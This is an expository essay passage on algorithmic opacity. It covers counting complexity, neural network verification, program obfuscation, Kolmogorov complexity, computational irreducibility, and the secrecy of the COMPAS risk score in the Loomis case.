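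She might also want to know how many of the possible forms the algorithm refuses. Counting the inputs for which a circuit outputs 1 is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P"), which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every counting problem of this type. Counting the refused forms is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any, since the count shows whether the number is zero. Counting can also be hard when deciding is trivial. If a bank refuses everyone whose answers match at least one of a hundred listed patterns, it obviously refuses somebody. But the patterns overlap, and nobody knows a fast method that counts the refused forms exactly for every such list.

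An approximate answer is much easier to get. The regulator can usually estimate the share of refusals to within about one percentage point by running the code on 10,000 random forms, though she can't distinguish a tiny share from zero.

There is recent evidence that some counting problems are hard. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a table with entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete even if every entry is 0 or 1. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs in November 2026 that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications can compute it. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old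 Math Problem* notes that software had checked Anthropic's proof but, according to the company's documentation, no human mathematician had. Even if both proofs are correct, they concern only circuits that do arithmetic, and P ≠ NP remains a conjecture.

### Verifying neural networks

A neural network with numerical inputs has far too many possible inputs to try them all. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks, and a simple version of the idea needs only one hidden layer.

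The formulas consist of clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A ReLU unit can compute

ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ − (1 − *x*₃)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. With one such unit per clause, let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of these units. It equals 1 exactly when every clause is true. The inputs might also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input, which is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly tell whether the first output ever reaches 1 while the second is 0 could quickly solve every formula of this kind.

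*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems built in a similar way, with up to 100 variables. The organisers know the right answers in advance, so they can use these problems to catch mistakes in the verifiers.

To avoid testing inputs one by one, many verifiers calculate the range of values that each unit can take. The single unit for the loan rule approves when 2 × job − debt − default is at least 1. For an applicant with a steady job and low debt, the total is 2 − default, which lies between 1 and 2 whatever the value of default. This one calculation shows that the rule approves all such applicants.

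With more layers, the ranges become too wide to settle the question. If two units always output the same number between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only their ranges must allow for any difference from −1 to 1. To narrow the ranges, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a unit switched on and one with it off, and recompute the ranges for each. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, although a good verifier can rule out most of them in large groups.

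The competition had eight teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. These are some of the 2026 problems:

| Network | Size | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 300 units, 5 inputs | The advice obeys a given rule throughout a region of flight conditions |
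| A filter for sentences sent to chatbots | 128 hidden units, 30 inputs | Every point in a box around a sentence and its variants gets the same class |
| A small vision transformer | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters, 150,528 inputs | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

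A problem can be on this list even if no verifier solved it. Most of these problems also concern a very small part of the function. For example, a verifier might prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture within 1/255 of one photograph of a dog. This establishes the output for infinitely many inputs, but not for a different photograph of the same dog.

Even these local questions can take too long to answer. In one test that Ladner and colleagues report, the verifier that went on to win the 2026 competition had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and more than 14% for one classifier.

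The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter turns a network into another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. A regulator who received the second network would therefore have a harder time learning the same thing.

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the function a verifier studies may differ from the one a computer runs. Ladner and colleagues point out that an input very close to a boundary can therefore break a rule on one system and obey it on another. For such inputs, the weights alone don't determine the output a person will see.

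None of these problems involves a network on the scale of a large language model. Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks have learned, mostly look for descriptions that fall short of proof.

### Open code that nobody can read

Relusplitter makes a network harder to analyse in order to test verifiers. Other people do the same to software in order to hide how it works. This practice, called *obfuscation*, turns a program into another that computes the same function but is difficult to understand.

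Virtual black-box obfuscation is the strongest kind of obfuscation anyone could hope for. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) explains informally that a person could do nothing with the obfuscated program that she could not also have done with black-box access to the original. If this were possible for every program, a company could publish its obfuscated code and reveal no more than it would by answering queries.

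Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that it isn't possible for every program. Their argument uses two long random strings, *a* and *b*, and a pair of programs:

- C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on *a* for a limited time. It outputs 1 if the result is *b*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an observer has D and one other program, which is either C or a blank program that always outputs 0. If she can only query the programs, she will almost certainly get only zeros, because she would have to guess *a* or give D a program that happens to turn *a* into *b*. If she has the code, she can give D the text of the other program, and D will output 1 if that program is C and 0 if it is the blank. Scrambling C makes no difference, because the scrambled version still turns *a* into *b*. Barak and his colleagues then combined C and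 D into one program, with an extra input to choose between them.

So for some functions, every version of the code reveals something that a feasible number of queries would not. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) proves that this is true even when the program is hidden in a quantum state. But the theorem by Barak and his colleagues concerns functions they designed to defeat obfuscation, and it doesn't rule out obfuscation that works well for other functions.

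A combination lock, a function that accepts only one secret string, can stay unknown even when its code is open. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) notes that cryptographers know how to obfuscate such functions in the black-box sense. Roughly, the code stores a scrambled version of the secret, scrambles each input in the same way, and compares the two. Someone who understands all of the code still has no better way to find the secret than guessing.

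Barak and his colleagues also defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of similar size compute the same function, nobody with limited computing power should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) notes that one way to achieve this is to replace every program with a lookup table. A bank that publishes its eight-row table hides whether its computer uses "if" statements or a single unit with three weights. A table for sixty questions would be far too large, so cryptographers look for methods that keep the program small. They published a candidate in 2013 and a construction based on better-studied assumptions in 2020, but both were far too slow for practical use.

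By itself, this kind of obfuscation guarantees only that the procedure is hidden, but it can also help to hide a fact about the function. Suppose the bank's form has 128 yes/no questions, and the code contains an extra line that stretches the 128 answers into 256 bits with a method G and approves the applicant if the result equals a stored string *v*. G is a pseudorandom generator, meaning that no feasible method can distinguish its outputs on random inputs from random strings.

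If the bank chose *v* at random, almost certainly no form matches it, and the line does nothing. If the bank chose a random secret form *s* and stored G(*s*), anyone who submits *s* gets a loan. A regulator can read all the code and still not know which the bank did, because finding out would require distinguishing an output of G from a random string.

She would at least see the suspicious line and could demand an explanation. With indistinguishability obfuscation, the bank could hide the line as well:

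1. A program with the useless line computes the same function as a program without it. If the bank pads them to the same length, their obfuscated versions look alike.
2. Replacing the random *v* with G(*s*) makes no difference that anyone can feasibly detect.

An obfuscated program with a working secret exception therefore looks just like one with no exception. The regulator has the complete code and can run it on any form, but she still can't find out whether a particular kind of applicant ever gets special treatment.

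Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation works for all circuits, then black-box obfuscation fails for every family of pseudorandom functions when the observer may have some side information. In that case, a pseudorandom function can look completely random to someone who only queries it, but its published code would still reveal more than the queries do, however the owner scrambles it.

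All the positive results about obfuscation beyond lookup tables depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, and such assumptions can fail. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies added that these were not an immediate and widespread threat. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* describes the significance of the findings as unclear. Neither report concerns obfuscation, but if a function cannot be reconstructed only because a cipher is secure, breaking the cipher would make reconstruction possible.

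### Is any of this true of a real bank?

A sceptic can object that these theorems, like the hardness results about learning from queries, are mostly about worst cases, and that a real bank's code is unlikely to be one. Programmers usually write code that their colleagues can maintain, and a bank has no good reason to put a Collatz search in its lending rule.

I think this objection is correct but limited. Citing Rice's theorem doesn't show that a particular algorithm is opaque, because the theorem applies equally to the language slow-add2 is written in. The verifier also answered about 95% of the questions in the test with image classifiers. And engineers can choose designs that are easier to analyse. Ladner and colleagues mention two-level lattice networks, which have special fast verification methods, and training methods that make networks easier to verify.

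An algorithm's function can be hard to know even if nobody has proved that it is. Nobody has proved that the Collatz procedure is impossible to analyse, and the evidence that it is hard is that many good mathematicians have failed. For a particular algorithm, such failures are stronger evidence of difficulty than a worst-case result. They are also less permanent evidence, because a proof of the Collatz conjecture would make the function known to anyone who could follow the proof.

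The objection is also weaker when someone wants to keep the function unknown. Cryptographers choose problems that seem hard for almost every random key, not just in the worst case, because a cipher that was hard to break for only a few keys would be useless.

Neural networks fall somewhere between ordinary code and encryption. Developers had trained the image classifiers in the test to make such guarantees possible, but the verifier still ran out of time on thousands of questions. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct outputs, which it can produce even if nobody can prove general facts about it from its weights.

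Instead of analysing the code herself, the regulator can require the bank to prove that its algorithm never refuses someone with a steady job and low debt, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. If the bank's programmers wrote the code with this guarantee in mind, they could begin it with a line that immediately approves all such applicants, and the proof would take a sentence. But a bank that bought a trained network might have no proof to give.

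## Is opacity the same as complexity?

Opacity and complexity are different properties. A bank that can't prove anything general about a network it has bought will probably say that the network is too complex, and it may be right. But an algorithm can be very simple and still have a function that nobody can work out, and anyone can look up the functions of some very complex algorithms. "Complex" also has several meanings, so an algorithm can be complex in one sense and simple in another.

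### Size, shortest description and running time

Three measures of complexity matter here:

- *Size* is the amount of material in the algorithm as written, such as lines of code, rows in a table or weights in a network.
- *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of symbols.
- *Running time* is the number of steps from an input to its output.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, write the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *s* as

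*K*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *s*},

where ℓ(*p*) is the length of a program *p*, and *U* is a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Choosing a different universal machine changes *K* by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other.

Writing 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse" turns an input-output table into a string, so the eight-row loan table becomes 11100000. Eight bits are too few for *K* to mean much, because of the constant. With thirty questions the string has about a billion bits, but if the bank approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else, a line or two of code can print the whole string. A program's length can also be misleading, since a thousand pages of code might do nothing except approve everyone.

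No program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits, and print the first one it found. But that program would itself be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So a person may have a table that follows a short rule and never find out that it does.

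Running time is different again. Slow-add2 fits on two lines but can take a trillion steps to compute something as simple as a sum.

### A table of coin tosses

Suppose the bank's form has ten yes/no questions, and the bank tosses a coin for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers and prints the results in a table. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than *k* bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one in a million tables of this length have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself. The bank's table is therefore almost certainly about as complex, in Kolmogorov's sense, as a table of its length can be.

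Yet the clerk can look up any applicant in seconds. A regulator who wants to know whether the bank ever refuses someone with a steady job and low debt can read the 256 relevant rows in a few minutes. She won't miss any underlying rule, because every decision was made by coin toss. On the function account, this algorithm is transparent to anyone with the printout. Similarly, nobody can derive the numbers in a telephone directory from the names, but people don't find the directory opaque.

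A random table for sixty questions would fill about 144 petabytes, and the regulator would have to go through a quarter of it because she couldn't infer any row from the others. Here complexity does prevent her from knowing the function. But neither length nor the lack of a pattern is enough by itself. She could easily understand an equally long table if its output depended on only one of the sixty answers, and the ten-question table shows that she could also know a function that has no pattern.

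### Short rules whose results are hard to foresee

In Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours, so a table with 2⁹ = 512 rows gives the complete function for one step. The function that maps a starting pattern to the pattern a thousand steps later is much harder to know.

In Conway's Game of Life, five live cells can form a glider, a shape that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. We can therefore predict without running the program that, on an otherwise empty grid, a glider will have moved exactly 250 cells diagonally after 1,000 steps. Another arrangement of five live cells, the R-pentomino, grows into an irregular sprawl that settles down only after 1,103 steps, which people discovered by running the program. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) notes that no program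 can always determine whether a starting pattern will live forever.

The Game of Life can run for a very long time, but a cryptographic hash function is hard to predict even though it finishes almost immediately. SHA-256, a US government standard, turns a message into 256 bits by putting each block of it through 64 rounds of simple operations. Its description takes a few pages and, unlike a pseudorandom function, it has no secret key. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff worked through one round with pencil and paper in under seventeen minutes. At that pace, hashing a short message by hand would take about eighteen hours. But changing one letter of the message changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without doing the calculation.

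Suppose the bank refuses an application exactly when the hash of its sixty answers begins with 58 zeros. There are 2⁵⁸ possible forms with a steady job and low debt. If the hash behaves like a random function, each form has a 1 in 2⁵⁸ chance of being refused, so the probability that the bank would refuse at least one of them is about 63%. Nobody knows a much better way to find out than trying the forms one by one, which could take nine years at a billion per second.

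This algorithm is simple by all three measures. Its code is short, the code is also a short description of the whole table, and each decision takes a tiny fraction of a second. The regulator has all the code but still can't find out whether the algorithm meets her requirement. As with other cryptographic functions, though, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called *logical depth*, which is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. A table of coin tosses is complex but not deep, because its shortest description is the table itself and printing it is quick. A Game of Life pattern after a million steps may be deep. Logical depth comes closer to capturing what makes results hard to foresee, but it doesn't explain the difficulty with a hash function, whose outputs can be computed quickly from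 a short description.

Zwirn and Delahaye also point out that if every output is a single yes or no, no output can be complex or deep, however hard it was to compute. A loan decision, for example, is one bit. The difficulty must therefore lie in how the outputs for different inputs are related.

### When is there no shortcut?

In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict what it will do without going through almost as many steps as the process itself. He emphasises that this can be true even if a person has all the information she needs, in principle, to predict it.

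Many of his examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 158, if the first row has a single black cell and 1 stands for black, the row after a thousand steps is "1110" written 500 times, followed by a 1. Computing every row up to that one would take about a million cell updates, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can write the row down directly. Zwirn and Delahaye could see no such formula for rules 30 and 110, which produce much less regular pictures.

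Wolfram thinks that practically every system whose behaviour is neither repetitive nor nested is irreducible. He derives this from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which almost all systems that don't behave in an obviously simple way perform equally sophisticated computations. A person or computer trying to predict such a system would then have no advantage over it. But the principle is a conjecture, and two machines that can compute the same things may still differ greatly in speed. For example, calculating 3¹⁶ by repeatedly multiplying by 3 takes fifteen multiplications, but repeated squaring (3, 9, 81, 6,561, 43,046,721) takes four.

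Several related results do have proofs:

- Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a modest factor, which grows as the square of a logarithm. A universal machine can run any other program with little delay, so a large shortcut for it would be a large shortcut for everything, and some functions provably have none.
- Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal. This doesn't rule out a shortcut for rule 110, because running another program on it takes many extra steps, and a shortcut might save only those.
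- Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. If many processors working side by side could predict it dramatically faster, they could do the same for all such problems, which most computer scientists doubt.

Zwirn also formally defines a function *f* as strongly irreducible if every program that computes *f*(*n*) must first compute *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n* − 1), or values very close to them. He proves that no program can compute *f*(*n*) for such a function more than a constant factor faster than the best program that lists all the values in order. One of his candidates counts how many of the first *n* starting patterns on a fixed list are still alive after *n* steps of the Game of Life. Computing this number seems to require running all *n* patterns, but he has no proof that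 the function meets the definition.

Irreducibility also differs from the regulator's problem, because it concerns how much computation one output takes, whereas she wants to know something about all of them. A program could compute the millionth row of rule 30, discard it and approve everyone, and its function would be obvious even if its steps had no shortcut. Zwirn reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found predictable large-scale properties in some automata that seem irreducible in detail. Strictly speaking, the concept doesn't apply to a finite table, because, as Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program for producing one fixed result is always something like "print" followed by the result.

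### Models too large to follow

People who work with machine learning have good reasons to blame opacity on scale. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced one form of opacity to the scale at which learning algorithms must operate to be useful. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* likewise notes that a model has too many weights for anyone to monitor during training or inspect easily afterwards, which makes it very difficult to tell what patterns the model uses.

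Lipton argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that opacity isn't peculiar to neural networks. Under a strict standard called *simulatability*, a person must be able to take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, a linear model with enough weights, or a deep enough decision tree (a set of nested questions that ends in a verdict), can be less transparent than a compact neural network. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

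Lipton also notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the work needed to reach one verdict. In a balanced tree with about a million endings, each applicant answers only twenty yes/no questions. An applicant can follow her own path in a minute, but the regulator might have to read hundreds of thousands of paths.

Lipton is right that people can no longer follow such models, but they may still be able to learn general facts about the models' functions. Suppose a bank asks a million yes/no questions, adds up a weight for each "yes", and approves anyone whose total reaches a threshold. Nobody could keep this model in mind. A regulator can still find the lowest possible score for someone with a steady job and low debt by adding the weight for a steady job to all the negative weights for the other questions, except the one for high debt. A laptop can compute this sum in well under a second,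 and if it reaches the threshold, the bank approves every such applicant.

### Søgaard's five properties

Søgaard asks which properties of deep neural networks are enough to make them opaque, and he distinguishes two kinds of opacity:

- A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot, upon inspection, say why, in general, it predicts an output *y* from an input *x*.
- A network is *training-opaque* when experts cannot, upon inspection, say how, in general, its parameters arose from its training data.

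The two correspond to different explanations a doctor might give for a diagnosis. She might point to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or she might say that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

To test whether a property makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that people already find transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network and checking whether the network becomes transparent would be a poor test, because it might have another source of opacity. He starts with small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines these frequencies as if the features were independent.

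| Property | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | works with continuous values | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | outputs don't change in proportion to inputs | no | no |
| Instrumentality | hidden units have no assigned meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | learns from small random batches, one after another | no | yes, unless the order makes no difference |

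To illustrate the effect of size, he imagines a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One can explain a verdict by saying that eight positive words outweighed four negative ones, but longer reviews soon contain more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory. The classifier is then inference-opaque. It isn't training-opaque, because each parameter is still a simple statistic that anyone can compute from the training data.

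He rejects continuity because small Naive Bayes classifiers use probabilities and people understand them well. Small decision trees and tax systems with thresholds are also understandable, though they are nonlinear. To show that two ReLU-style steps are still manageable, he gives a function that returns *x* up to 15, 4*x* + 3 from 15 to 30, and 12*x* + 19 above 30. He rejects instrumentality because mass, like a hidden unit, combines several inputs into one quantity (volume times density), and physicists have no trouble using it to calculate momentum.

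A network's training history can't affect its inference-opacity. In principle, randomly chosen weights could exactly match those of a trained network, and the two networks would be equally hard to interpret. Training history does affect training-opacity. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it learned from randomly ordered batches and nobody recorded the order. Some incremental methods avoid this. ID5R, for example, builds the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

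One objection is that these properties may cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, and he offers the bold hypothesis that none exist. He concedes that he can't prove size is the only source of opacity.

### Does size settle the matter?

Søgaard's result about training supports the distinction between opacity and complexity, since it applies even to a network with two parameters, which is hardly complex. His result about inference is more of a problem for the distinction, because if every sufficiently large model is inference-opaque and no small one is, then inference opacity and large size always occur together.

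Neither half of this is quite right when the question is whether we can know the function. A network with a billion weights gives the same output for every input if all the weights in its last layer are zero, as an expert can see immediately. Søgaard partly allows for such cases, because he says that the trouble arises when a problem has no sparse solution, one that relies on only a few parameters. So size matters when nobody can reduce it, and irreducible size is closer to Kolmogorov complexity than to a count of weights. Even irreducible size doesn't always prevent knowledge of the function. The linear model with a million weights might have no shorter description, and Søgaard would call it inference-opaque, but the regulator can get her guarantee by computing a single sum.

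The hash is a problem for the other half. Its code is tiny, yet no expert can tell by inspecting it why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. Søgaard could answer that his hypothesis is about models that learn from data. He could also say that the hash only looks small, because writing out all 64 rounds as one circuit takes roughly a hundred thousand gates. But this counts running time as size, since a hash runs the same few instructions again and again. In a plain fully connected network, each prediction uses each weight once, so size and running time grow together, and it is hard to tell which of them causes the opacity.

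Beisbart thinks the number of steps matters less. He argues that if a scientist could reliably use a climate model's equations to work out the effects of changes, the simulation would no longer be opaque to her, even though the computer would be doing just as many calculations.

### How much of opacity does complexity explain?

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) calls complexity a potentially misleading proxy for interpretability, although researchers often assume that simple models are automatically easier to interpret. It points out that a very simple one-layer neural network is equivalent to ordinary linear regression, yet people usually put the two at opposite ends of the scale. Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, finds that people achieve interpretability in different ways in different cases, so a single measure of simplicity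 probably wouldn't capture it.

Measures of how the outputs behave seem more useful than counts of weights or steps. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures how many inputs a model uses, how much they interact, and how many have non-monotone effects, where raising the input sometimes raises the prediction and sometimes lowers it. A model with low values on all of these can still be complex, according to the paper, but such properties can save a regulator a great deal of work. Suppose the engineers of the sixty-question algorithm can guarantee that a less favourable answer never helps an applicant. The regulator then has to submit only one form, with a steady job, low debt and the worst answer to each of the other 58 questions. If the bank approves it, the bank approves all 2⁵⁸ forms with a steady job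 and low debt, however long the code is.

Complexity causes opacity when a person has more to go through than she can manage and no pattern, proof or guarantee that lets her skip most of it. Most people who face a large neural network are probably in this situation. But the opacity can disappear while the complexity remains, as it did when the student saw why slow-add2 adds. Opacity can also occur with almost no complexity, as it does for the former clerk with the incomplete log.

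Making a network smaller does not reliably make it less opaque, so opacity is not just complexity. Søgaard mentions pruning methods that remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million weights would still have 50,000. Even a network small enough to print on one page would help the regulator only if she could prove something about it, and so far nobody can prove such things about the decisions of a bank that uses SHA-256 to decide loans.

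## Is opacity the same as secrecy?

Secrecy is one of the most common causes of opacity, but the two are different. Secrecy is the act of withholding information, as when a bank keeps its code from applicants, while an algorithm is opaque to anyone who doesn't know its function and can't work it out. If a bank publishes a lending rule built on SHA-256, the rule isn't secret, but the regulator still can't find out whether it ever refuses someone with a steady job and low debt.

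### Burrell's three forms

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* separates three forms of opacity:

- *Deliberate concealment.* A company or government agency keeps an algorithm to itself, perhaps to protect an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming it.
- *Lack of technical literacy.* Reading code is a specialist skill, so most people couldn't do much with the code if they had it.
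- *Mismatch.* Machine learning at scale relies on calculations with a great many variables, which don't fit the way people reason. Even a specialist with the code may be unable to follow them.

Chesterman makes a similar division. He relies on courts to end secrecy and on experts to explain systems that are merely complicated. For systems that are opaque by nature, he thinks we may need new forms of explanation, or may have to either accept that some machine decisions can't be explained or keep machines from making them. His example is AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee said that in their first game it made a move no human would have played, and its programmers couldn't explain how it developed its strategies.

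On the function account, concealment makes information unavailable, while the other two forms of opacity leave a person with information she can't use. Lack of literacy is the easier of those two to fix, because an applicant who can't read code can hire someone who can. Several forms can also affect the same algorithm. If a bank conceals a network that nobody understands, disclosing the network won't make it understandable.

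### Müller's three depths

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, classifies opacity by who is ignorant and whether they could overcome their ignorance. *Shallow* opacity affects people subject to a system's decisions. For example, a bank may say only that "the system has decided", although it could find out why. *Standard* opacity affects experts too, and Müller associates it with machine learning. *Deep* opacity is impossible even for experts to remove.

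His abstract defines deep opacity as the case in which analysts can't know what a system might do, but his argument for it is about data. He asks, for instance, whether someone could identify the people in an anonymous dataset, or what information anyone could derive from it. He answers that we can know only what a particular method reveals about a particular dataset. We can't know what future methods will reveal, or what combining the dataset with another one will reveal.

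The abstract and the argument are about different ideas. If *f* is the function that a system computes, the abstract is about the value of *f*(*x*) for inputs *x* that nobody has tried. The argument is about a fixed dataset *d* and the value of *g*(*d*) for every method *g*, including methods that nobody has invented. Suppose the bank keeps its applicants' answers in a file without names. Everyone may know all eight rows of the loan table and still have no idea what a stranger could learn by comparing the file with a list of recent layoffs. A Go program, on the other hand, can be unpredictable without holding any personal data. The two ideas are the same only if "the system" means everything that anyone might do with the data, which the function account doesn't cover.

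"Cannot possibly know" also seems too strong for the idea about data. Müller himself describes a technique called *local differential privacy*. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever defaulted on a loan. Each person tosses a coin, then tells the truth on heads and gives a random answer on tails. If a share *p* of them have defaulted, the expected share of "yes" answers is *p*/2 + 1/4, so 40% "yes" answers suggests that about 30% have defaulted. But someone who has defaulted says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. One person's answer can therefore change the odds that she has defaulted by a factor of at most three, whatever other data an analyst has and whatever method the analyst uses, including methods nobody has invented yet.

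### What would publication change?

An algorithm is no longer secret once its holder publishes everything it has, including the code, any weights and the records. If people still can't work out the algorithm's function, secrecy wasn't the only cause of its opacity.

By this test, publication ends Müller's shallow opacity, at least for people who can read the code or find someone who can, but it doesn't necessarily end standard opacity. Publishing a dataset can also worsen the data problem he worries about, because more people can then try to combine it with other sources. He mentions databases that their owners released as anonymous before someone found a way to identify the people in them.

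An algorithm may be secret or public, and in either case reconstructing its input-output function may be possible or impossible. Two of the cases below come from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit further crimes.

| | People can work out the function | People cannot work it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | How COMPAS scores depend on age, if a reconstruction from public records is right | How COMPAS scores depend on answers to survey questions |
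| **Published** | A short rule for predicting arrests | The image classifier VGG16 |

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives the short rule. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 19 or 20, is 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors at any age. Anyone can apply the rule in seconds, and can also criticise it. For example, it counts a 20-year-old man with no record as a risk, but not a 23-year-old man with three priors. Rudin and colleagues use the rule, which they don't recommend, to show that people who can see what a model computes don't have to trust it blindly.

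VGG16's developers released its weights, so anybody can run it on any picture, but we still can't use the weights to say in general which pictures it will label as dogs.

### Eric Loomis and his score

In February 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a COMPAS assessment, which uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. Chesterman recounts that the judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison. He could see his scores, but neither he nor his lawyer could see how COMPAS had calculated them, because its seller, Equivant (then called Northpointe), treats the calculation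 as a trade secret.

Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him without dissent in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating due process if the judge observes certain "limitations and cautions". One is that the report to the judge must mention that the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court whether this refusal had prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

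The caution makes judges aware that they don't know the function, but it doesn't help them work it out. Rudin and colleagues discuss the law professor Brandon Garrett's point that it was ironic for the Wisconsin court to rely on judges' freedom to discount the score, since a judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Suppose a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme that isn't in the database. A judge who doesn't know how many points the score assigns to age or criminal record can't tell how much to take off for the programme.

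Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to find. One man in Florida whose record included cocaine trafficking and the battery of a pregnant woman had a COMPAS score of 1 for violence, the lowest possible. Outsiders can't tell whether somebody mistyped his data, the program miscalculated, or the formula gives such people low scores. Anyone who knew the function could check by recalculating his score from his record.

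### Working backwards from the lowest scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reconstructed part of COMPAS from public records in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica had published scores and criminal records for defendants there, and the researchers added probation data from the county clerk. They worked from a log of past scores, as the former bank clerk did, without querying COMPAS.

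Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score before the program converts it to the scale from 1 to 10. Here *w* stands for a weight that may differ from term to term:

score = −*w* × age − *w* × age at first arrest + *w* × history of violence + *w* × vocation and education + *w* × history of noncompliance

The last three quantities are subscales, each combining several questionnaire items. The guide lists the items but not how to combine them.

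The researchers got around this with an argument about the lowest scores:

1. Only the two age terms can lower the score. The subscales can raise it or leave it alone.
2. Among people of a given age, the lowest score therefore belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has the minimum on every subscale.
3. If the data contain such a person at most ages, the lowest score at each age shows the effect of age without the subscales.
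4. If the formula in the guide is right, these lowest scores should fall on a straight line.

In the reconstruction of the general score, which covers all crimes, each additional year of age lowers the score by 0.056 points up to about 33, by 0.033 points from then until about 50, and by 0.021 points after that. The yearly drop shrinks more in the violence score, from 0.205 points before about 22 to 0.026 points after about 48.

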